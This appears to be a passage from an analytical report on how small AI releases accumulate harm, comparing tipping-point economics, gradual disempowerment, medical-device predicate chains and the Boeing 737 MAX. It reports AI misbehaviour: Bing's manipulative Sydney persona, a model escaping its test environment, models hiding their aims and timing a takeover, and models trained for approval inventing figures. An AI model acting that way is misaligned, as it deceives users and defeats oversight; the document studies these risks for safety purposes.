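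The Sydney persona is a mild example of harmful AI behavior that spread to later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to call itself Sydney in early 2023 and was moody, manipulative and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the persona entered the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring it out even in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, Meta. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the persona, so they seem to have corrected the behavior faster than it spread.

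### What a careful step can reveal

These models treat the threshold as known, but in practice people have to decide how far to go without knowing where it is. The economists Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger studied this problem for climate change in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, a working paper from 2012, and in *Watch Your Step* (2014). Their policymaker knows that some temperature will trigger an irreversible change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, but not which temperature. Leaving out random shocks and a further adjustment for distrust of the probabilities, the value of the best policy is

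V₀ = u + β × [(1 − h) × V₀′ + h × V₁′]

Here u is the benefit enjoyed now, β is the weight given to the future, and h is the chance of crossing the threshold in the coming period. V₀′ is the value of the future if the world has not crossed it, and V₁′ the value if it has. Extra emissions raise both u and h. If a step adds 2 percentage points to the chance of crossing, and crossing would cause a loss equivalent to 500, then the step carries an expected loss of about 10, even if it turns out not to cross the threshold. In their simulations, Lemoine and Traeger found that including this expected loss and the other effects of tipping points raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent.

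The policymaker also learns. If the temperature has already reached a certain level without triggering the change, that level is safe. This sounds like support for releasing AI in steps, but a safe step tells the policymaker about the ground already covered, and the next step leads onto new ground. Suppose there is an even chance that a threshold lies somewhere in the next ten steps, with each step equally likely. The first step then carries a 5 percent risk. After nine safe steps, the chance that there is a threshold at all has dropped from 50 to 9 percent, but the tenth step carries the whole of that 9 percent. The policymaker has good reason to feel safer about the path as a whole, and yet the next step is nearly twice as risky as the first. (Someone who started out thinking a nearby threshold much more likely than a distant one could find the next step less risky each time.)

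Small steps may not be the best way to explore. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, considered several users of a shared resource, such as a fish stock, that collapses if their total use exceeds an unknown limit. He found that if the collapse is equally disastrous however far they exceed the limit, they should increase their use at most once and then keep it at that level. Reaching a given level in two steps carries the same total risk as reaching it in one, but delays the benefits. If the damage depends on how far the users exceed the limit, Diekert found that gradual experiments can make sense.

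A chatbot that is slightly too flattering does slightly too much harm, so a developer can approach the right setting in small steps. But if losing control of an AI system is all or nothing, approaching the threshold slowly doesn't make crossing it any safer. Diekert's threshold is fixed, but an AI developer may be able to use the time between releases to move the threshold further away, for instance by improving safeguards. This seems a better argument for small steps than the hope of noticing the threshold just before crossing it.

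Players are also more cautious when they have more to lose. Diekert found that competing users can still coordinate on restraint if the current safe level of use is valuable enough. If it is worth little, they take more risk than is best for the group. By analogy, an AI company that expects to fail without a better model has less reason to be careful than one that is already profitable.

All this learning requires damage to follow soon after someone crosses the threshold. *Inertia Risk* (2020), by the economists Anne-Sophie Crépin and Eric Nævdal, models catastrophes in which the danger lags behind its physical cause. An ice sheet, for example, can go on melting long after the temperature has stopped rising. If damage from AI becomes visible six releases after the crossing, developers can know only that the levels they reached at least six releases ago are safe. In the stock model that crosses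 the threshold at the 16th release, developers would reach the 21st still believing that every release so far had been safe.

Noisy measurements make the problem worse. Tankov (2025) modelled emission cuts by people who are reluctant to cut before a tipping point but fear the consequences of crossing it, and who can detect the crossing only imperfectly. Their best policy alternates between strong and weak measures as the perceived danger rises and falls. Climate policymakers can at least measure temperature, but AI has no agreed scale for how much change has accumulated, so a developer may not know whether a new release has gone beyond the range of earlier ones.

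### Whether learning favours slow or fast adoption

Economists have also asked how quickly society should adopt AI if people can learn about its dangers along the way. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman concluded in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that adoption should be gradual, and typically slow at first and faster later. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may also lead to a disaster. The damage is greater if more of the economy uses the technology, and some industries may be unable to switch back afterwards. People learn how likely the technology is to be dangerous by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. For example, if there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one causes disaster with 10 percent probability each year, then after ten years without a disaster the chance that it is dangerous falls to 26 percent.

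Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with productivity. Companies that do not pay for all the damage adopt it too quickly. A rule that treats every industry alike helps, but it generally cannot produce the best outcome.

Joshua Gans (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumed that regulators learn about harms from real use, so delaying adoption also delays the evidence. This assumption generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it later.

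A simple calculation shows why the two models disagree. Suppose a hidden fault does 100 units of damage a year if everyone uses the product, and that full use gives regulators enough evidence to find the fault after two years on average. The expected damage is 200 units. If only a tenth of people use the product and evidence accumulates a tenth as fast, the fault does 10 units of damage a year for an average of twenty years, so the expected damage is still 200. Slower adoption has delayed the benefits without reducing the expected damage. But if regulators would find the fault in two years regardless of use, for instance through laboratory research, the expected damage falls to 20 when only a tenth of people use the product.

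Each model therefore fits some harms better than others. A developer needs about 3,000 users to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in a thousand, so a small, closely watched trial is enough. For a harm that affects one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million users, and Gans's argument is stronger. His argument weakens if the rare harm is a catastrophe, because even one case is too many. It also weakens if people cannot undo adoption, because the damage that remains after the discovery grows with the number of users.

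### Many small harms and one collapse

Some writers on AI think accumulated harm could lead to an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. People usually picture such a catastrophe as sudden, with a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive type and contrasts it with an accumulative type, in which many lesser harms weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

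She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals exploit security holes in household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments cannot organise a joint response because each is struggling with its own crisis and failing infrastructure. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

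Kasirzadeh explains the collapse through the connections between economic, political and military systems. A disturbance in one can spread to the others and grow as it spreads, as when a failed power station overloads its neighbours. Every harm also leaves society less able to correct itself, so a blackout that people would have coped with in 2025 could be fatal in 2040. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor by itself.

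She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble can spread quickly, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because economies recovered. The same connections also helped scientists share data and companies produce vaccines within a year. Since greater connection speeds up both harm and repair, she needs to explain why harm would outpace repair.

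Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that acknowledging the complexity is an advantage, because regulators then know what to monitor. That would be more convincing if she had specified some of the quantities. She leaves the critical thresholds and the dynamic modelling to future work, so her hypothesis does not settle whether society is in the first row of the table above or the last. Her imagined collapse also begins with an attack on three continents at once, which is not a small event and might be a catastrophe even in a healthy society.

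Her point about monitoring is stronger. Researchers who study privacy, bias and misinformation seldom work with those who study catastrophes, so nobody may be responsible for tracking how one kind of harm makes another worse. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network would be useful even if accumulated harm never threatened humanity's survival.

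### When the changes weaken the people who would correct them

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot work without people. Companies need workers, and workers' wages pay for most of what companies sell. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI replaces most human work, much of this dependence disappears, and the incentive to look after people may disappear with it.

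Something similar could happen to states. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to educate them and listen to them, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives off AI profits to today's *rentier states*, which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Culture also has a safeguard, because an ideology that badly harms the community that holds it tends to disappear when that community loses out to others. If AI systems can spread ideas without human help, this selection no longer protects people.

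This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that supervises its AI closely may lose business to one that does not, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may worry about a rival that does not. The process could also seem beneficial for a long time. In one path that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A government that watched wages would conclude in those early years that all was well, so the harm would appear late, as Goodin and Waldner feared.

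They give no rates, but the stock model can show why weakened correction is dangerous. If the share corrected starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.012 for every unit of accumulated harm, the stock after five releases is 3.6, compared with 3.4 if correction had kept its full strength. Few people would notice the difference. But at full strength the stock would level off at 5, while with weakened correction it passes 8 at the 23rd release. By then, correction is removing about as much harm per release as it ever will. The stock is growing by only 0.17 per release and seems to be levelling off, but its growth speeds up afterwards.

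One objection is that these systems keep each other in check. Voters can demand redistribution if the economy stops rewarding people, and governments can regulate companies that flood the culture with addictive content. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between systems can work in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to sway both politicians and public opinion for decades. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one system can shift the burden to another. If the state supports everyone with income from AI, people rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

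The reply shows only that checks and balances may fail. The tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but many governments still taxed cigarettes, banned advertising and reduced smoking. Income from elsewhere also doesn't always make a state indifferent to its people. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong, though it also continued to need its citizens' work and taxes. Pensioners have considerable political influence even though they do little paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could correctly answer that pensioners live in societies where most other adults work, but no country has yet tried doing without most adults' work.

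The argument is strongest about timing. People have the most power to set limits while companies and states still need them, but the harm is also hardest to see then. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure the loss of influence directly, for instance by tracking the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also separate *absolute disempowerment*, in which people can no longer meet basic needs, from *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but have less and less say. Their argument makes relative disempowerment quite plausible. Absolute disempowerment would also require people to fail, possibly over many years, to protect their property, pensions and votes.

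### Whether a warning will come first

Anyone who relies on correction expects serious trouble before fatal trouble. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that this would not help. They divide the future into a time before AI could kill everyone or resist correction, and a time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. In online material for the book, reproduced in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, they compare such testing to making a co-worker the pretend dictator of a town to find out how he would rule a country. His good behaviour proves little, because people in the town can still beat him up if he abuses his power.

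The computer scientist Boaz Barak, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He pointed out that many generations of models will follow, each slightly more capable and slightly more trusted than the last. In his version of the story, the co-worker runs a town, then a province, then a country, and would have to hide his intentions perfectly the whole time while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thought this very unlikely and expected to see failures "growing in magnitude" long before a catastrophe. He wrote that if things end badly, it will be because developers had many chances and missed them all.

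A commenter responded that gradual progress does not remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". This is correct, but we can't tell from it how large the gap is. Another participant compared crossing the gap to taking a machine from America to Australia, where conditions are different but the machine usually still works. Whether safety methods will carry over in the same way depends on what a more powerful model does differently.

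One possible difference is that a model able to cause a moderate disaster might foresee that people would respond by shutting it down, and so do nothing until it was strong enough to win. The moderate disaster that people could have learned from would then never happen. A commenter on Barak's essay imagined that every model above some level of ability can reliably hide its aims, and that a takeover requires a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only models below the first level, which, unlike the dangerous ones, would be bad at hiding their aims.

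Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of seizing power now. If it waits, its developer will probably replace it within a year or so, so waiting makes sense only if the chance that a later model shares its aims, multiplied by the chance that this later model succeeds, is above 10 percent. If successive models have unrelated aims, the product is small, and an ambitious model should act early, though it will probably fail in public. If each model passes its aims on to the next, for example because developers train new models on text that older ones wrote, the model should wait. Barak granted that models might have some affinity for later generations and said that researchers need to study this. Much of the disagreement depends on whether models pass on their aims, which seems easier to test by experiment than most questions in this debate.

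The waiting argument applies only to harm that a model hides on purpose. Accidents and criminal misuse of AI still happen in the open, and both can alert the public well before any takeover. But a government that learns from these incidents how to prevent AI-assisted fraud may still not know how to recognise a model that is pretending to be obedient.

Even a relevant warning helps only if developers respond with the right fix. One critic in the same discussion wrote that failures are already growing and that companies respond with "one-off patches" while the underlying problem remains. Another warned against treating a falling rate of bad behaviour as progress. Training a model not to do what testers have caught it doing may make it honest, or it may make it better at avoiding detection.

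A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. The evidence so far fits Barak's expectation better, in that AI models do fail visibly. For example, the model that found a way out of its test environment at OpenAI in 2026 did not wait until it could do so unnoticed. But if such incidents suddenly stopped, it would be hard to tell whether models had become safe or had learned to hide this behavior.

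## The record of medical devices and aircraft

Barak and his critics disagree about AI models that nobody has built yet. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have followed a similar practice for about fifty years, often approving a new product by comparing it with an older one. In each industry, investigators have traced a notorious failure back through the approvals that led to it.

Most medical devices reach the American market through the *510(k)* route. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, this means that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may have come through the same route, as may its own predicate, in a chain going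 back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress set up the system. The stricter alternative is premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, points out that equivalence to an earlier device (the predicate) supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new hazards. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device can be just as dangerous and still pass. The key legal terms are also vague, so over time the FDA has cleared heavily altered devices as equivalent to established ones.

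Surgeons use surgical meshes to support weak tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, and the average chain of predicates went back seven generations. If each of seven steps raised the failure rate by 5 percent, too little for reviewers to detect, the last device would fail 41 percent more often than the first.

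### A hip with 95 ancestors

The best-known chain leads to the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Congress intended high-risk devices like the ASR XL to need premarket approval, and allowed them to use the 510(k) route only until the FDA wrote the necessary rules. By the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using that route.

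The application relied on three features: a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal-on-metal contact, and unusually large balls of 57 to 63 millimetres. DePuy compared the features with different predicates, none of which had all three. Some of the predicates for the large balls came from partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than a metal cup. Even if every comparison was accurate, the combination would still have been untested.

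For the metal-on-metal contact, the chain led back to three artificial hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Selection had removed all three from use long before 2008, because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. The 510(k) rules still allowed a manufacturer to use them as the standard of safety for a new product. The new product could therefore be harmful without each generation being slightly worse than the one before, because the chain started from a bad design.

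A better-supported metal-on-metal hip, the Metasul, was available for comparison. Its balls measured at most 32 millimetres, and its cup had a layer of plastic between two layers of metal. A later study in *The Lancet*, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2 percent for every extra millimetre of ball. If that holds across all sizes, a hip with a 57-millimetre ball fails about 1.6 times as often as one with a 32-millimetre ball. A designer who enlarged the ball one millimetre at a time would have had trouble noticing the increase in failures at each step.

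Doctors did find the fault, mainly because other countries kept registries of joint replacements. The Australian registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of these hips were replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all hips combined. DePuy had withdrawn the ASR XL from Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg thought that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before release, because the high rate of repeat surgery was already visible in the Australian data after nine months.

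The correction lag in the United States was therefore about 25 months. The FDA was slower than the manufacturer. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) recounts that the FDA did not order makers of metal-on-metal hips to carry out follow-up studies until May 2011. More than half a million Americans had received such hips across all brands. A recall stops sales, but removing a hip that has already been implanted requires another operation. The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hip replacements until 2016, forty years after Congress passed the original law.

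### Devices descended from recalled ones

One hip implant is too small a sample to show how common such failures are. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for devices likely to cause grave injury or death. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 (44 percent) relied on a predicate that had itself had a Class I recall.

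Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Compared with matched controls, devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). If the recalled predicates caused the whole difference, avoiding them would have prevented up to 44% × (1 − 1/6.4), or about 37%, of the serious recalls in the sample.

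That is surely too high. A recalled predicate may be a sign of a difficult type of product or a careless manufacturer, and either way the new device might have failed no matter which predicate its maker cited. But the study misses some inherited faults, because it counts only Class I recalls. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) shows that the agency put the ASR XL recall one class lower, so a new hip implant based on that device would not have counted as descended from a recalled one.

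*Association between regulatory submission characteristics and recalls* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) also found a link with recalls, among devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. MedTech Dive reports that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to have a recall. The study also gives some support for waiting before using a device as a predicate. A one-standard-deviation increase in the age of the newest predicate was associated with a 6.8 percent lower probability of recall. This fits the account of selective breeding by Taleb and colleagues, in which the faults of an older variant have had more chances to appear. The effect is small, though, and older predicates may belong to simpler products.

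Most devices never have a serious recall. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, counted 3,194 plastic surgery devices that came through the 510(k) route between 2008 and 2023. Manufacturers recalled 197 of them, or 6.2 percent, but only 11 of these recalls were Class I. Even if Class I recalls were 6.4 times as common, about 98 percent of devices would avoid one. A low recall rate can also mean that nobody is checking for harm. Without the foreign registries, the ASR XL might have gone without a recall for years longer.

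Stricter review does not obviously solve the problem. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed more than 28,000 devices and found that those with full premarket approval had a recall hazard 2.7 times that of 510(k) devices, and a high-risk recall hazard 7.3 times as high. Products can therefore pass a demanding review and still need correction. The comparison does not show that clinical data make devices more dangerous, since the strict route exists for the riskiest products. Rita Redberg, a co-author of the hip study, told her university, UCSF (2013), that premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that over a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the last decade had serious recalls. The researchers found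 few consistent features that would have identified these devices in advance, and concluded that the devices need closer monitoring after approval.

The FDA has been slow to act on the inheritance problem. In September 2023 it published a draft of *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, which advises manufacturers to prefer predicates without a design-related recall. This advice would not be binding even when final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists the guidance under the heading "Under Construction".

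### Medical AI on the same route

Most medical AI has also reached the American market through the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 products that the FDA had listed by 2023, most of them for radiology. About 97 percent came through that route, and only six have public summaries that mention a randomised trial.

Many of these products descend from devices that contain no AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* lists 141 main predicates for products cleared in 2024, and 50 of them did not use AI. The FDA may therefore have judged a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan equivalent to ordinary imaging software, which makes quite different mistakes. Where several of the 2024 products shared a predicate, the FDA had typically cleared it only 1.4 years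 earlier, which leaves little time for faults to appear in use.

In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance that lets manufacturers skip some of these comparisons. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes along with its product. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. This could make accumulation easier to control, because reviewers see the whole series of changes at once and can set limits on the end result. It could also make accumulation harder to detect if reviewers approve each planned change separately and nobody later tests their combined effect.

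### How 201 changes became one aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX, which it approved in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative of that design. Boeing had been leaning towards an entirely new aircraft, but changed its mind in 2011, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of jets from Boeing's rival Airbus (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Updating the 737 was quicker and cheaper, and was meant to let airlines' pilots switch to the new version without simulator training.

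Under the FAA's rules, a manufacturer that significantly changes a certified design must bring it up to current standards. The manufacturer does not have to update areas that the change does not affect, or meet standards that would add little to safety or be impractical. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the version before it, including 94 changes to the aircraft's systems and 36 to its propulsion.

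Several of the changes led to others. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions, the new position tended to push the nose up, which can cause a stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down automatically. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) states that MCAS was meant to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

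In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing also got an exemption from a newer rule on cockpit warnings, after arguing that compliance would cost too much for the safety it added. As a result, the MAX lacked a display that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. That display had been standard on new types of airliner since 1982.

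A faulty sensor could now make the aircraft dive repeatedly while many alarms sounded, and the pilots might never have heard of the system causing the dives. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

An international panel of aviation authorities examined the 737 MAX's certification in 2019. The House Committee quotes the panel's finding that the FAA's process was effective for "discrete changes" but did not adequately address "cumulative effects". *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports another finding, that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted.

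Still, the MAX fits the pattern of accumulation less well than the panel's phrase suggests, because a reviewer with all the facts could have spotted the worst fault by looking at MCAS alone. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing had also known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The FAA received neither warning. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff had decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and more training.

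The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. A separate committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts whether the MAX would have been safer if it had been certified as a wholly new type, and they said it would not. That answer is plausible for MCAS, since a company can also withhold information when it applies for a new certificate. It is less convincing for the cockpit warnings, because one of Boeing's main reasons for seeking the exception was to match the older fleet, and a new type would have had no older fleet.

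In this case, small steps gave everyone a reason to treat a large change as a small one. The link to the older 737 was worth a great deal of money, and Boeing could keep it only if each difference looked minor. Any company that profits when its product is judged much the same as before will tend to choose descriptions that support that judgment.

### How flying became safer

Aviation's long record is nevertheless the best evidence for correction in any industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torralba of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines,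 counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Individual years vary a lot because a single crash can account for much of a year's deaths, as when an Air India crash killed 241 people on board in June 2025.

Part of the improvement came from better engines, radar and weather forecasts, which would have been developed anyway. But much of it came from the way the industry handles accidents. International rules require the country where an accident happens to investigate it, in order to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Flight recorders preserve the flight data and the pilots' conversation. The investigators usually work independently of the regulator that approved the aircraft, so they can criticise the approval.

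The industry also learned to share reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Partly in response, the FAA and NASA set up a programme in 1976 that collects confidential reports from crews and publishes the lessons.

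The day before the Lion Air crash in 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the controls MCAS was moving. They landed safely in Jakarta. Aviation has the best reporting habits of any industry, but the captain recorded only some of the warnings in the maintenance log and did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know how serious the fault was or how to stop it.

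The last tool is the power to ground a fleet. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second. China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The delay was partly the FAA's decision. In December 2018 its staff had estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the grounding, the repair became more than a quick software update. Engineers found further safety problems, and the FAA did not let the MAX return to service until November 2020.

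Financial pressure was a weaker check, and it came only after people had died. Before the crashes, Boeing was earning an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each MAX and had more than 3,600 orders. The crisis had cost the company nearly $19 billion by January 2020, which must have made later managers more careful. But airlines could not all have gone elsewhere, because Boeing has only one large rival.

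### Limits of the comparison

Investigators chose the ASR XL and the MAX because both failed, and nobody publishes the ancestry of hip implants that work. Boeing had delivered thousands of 737s before the MAX, and the House staff describe the aircraft as dependable, so products approved by comparison can have a good safety record. These two cases can show how approval by comparison fails, through a poor starting point or an untested combination, but they can't show how often it fails.

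The aviation record is hard to apply to AI because AI models change much faster than aircraft. The MAX had carried passengers for 22 months when the FAA grounded it, and there was no successor ready that could have carried over its faults. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, a developer would have released about nine more in that time. Aircraft also stay much the same for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers on thousands of similar planes. However, an AI developer that still controls its model can restore an old version much faster than a surgeon can replace a hip implant.

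The biggest difference between aircraft and medical devices may be in how people notice harm. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can use the wreckage to find the cause. A faulty hip implant shows up only as a higher rate of problems that patients with good implants also have. Much of the harm that a chatbot might do, such as deepening a delusion or giving poor medical advice, would also show up only as a higher rate. To detect it, researchers need to know which version each person used and how that version's users fared compared with everyone else. Joint registries record this for hip implants. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news reports, which can't be used to calculate a rate because they don't count the users who came to no harm.

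## Experiments on AI models and their users

Researchers can get the kind of information that joint registries hold by running experiments in which they decide who uses which version of a chatbot. They can also have models compete, revise their own work or train other models, and count the faults at each step. But most of these experiments last minutes or hours, and many use another AI model in place of the public, so they usually miss harm that takes months to appear.

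### Competition for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote one-paragraph sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, short campaign speeches from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions always told them to stay faithful to the source.

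El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one message. El and Zou then trained the writing model in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained it to imitate the message that most characters preferred and discarded the other. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the characters' thoughts on both messages.

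The researchers applied both methods to two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and had each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for misrepresentation, populist language, encouragement of unsafe behaviour and "disinformation", defined as any figure that was not in the source.

El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent increase in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour.

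"6.3 percent more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of its contests, where equally good models would each win 50 percent. The sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs, so the table below keeps each run's results together.

| Setting | Model and method | Contests won | Fault | Share of messages before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% |
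| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Invented figures | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% → 5.53% |

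The largest effect is Qwen's on social media, where posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One of them reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, although the article reported at least 78. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing is much less impressive, since it amounts to three or four extra pitches. GPT-4o judged every set of messages three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after training.

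In the second row, Qwen's pitches became more misleading even though they did not win more contests, so part of the increase may come from the training itself rather than from any reward for deceit. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate these causes, but El and Zou did not include one.

They also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a life story. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by 19 and 18 percent on average. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Faults became more common in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 with the first audience. The experiment suggests that competing for approval did little to remove these faults and often made them more common.

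The simulation ends with the purchase, so it cannot show what happens once people discover the deception. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer who received a case made of something else could return it, post a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know better and punish false claims. They also tested the Llama pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent). But those choices came from only 38 people, who said which description would make them more likely to buy and did not have to use the product.

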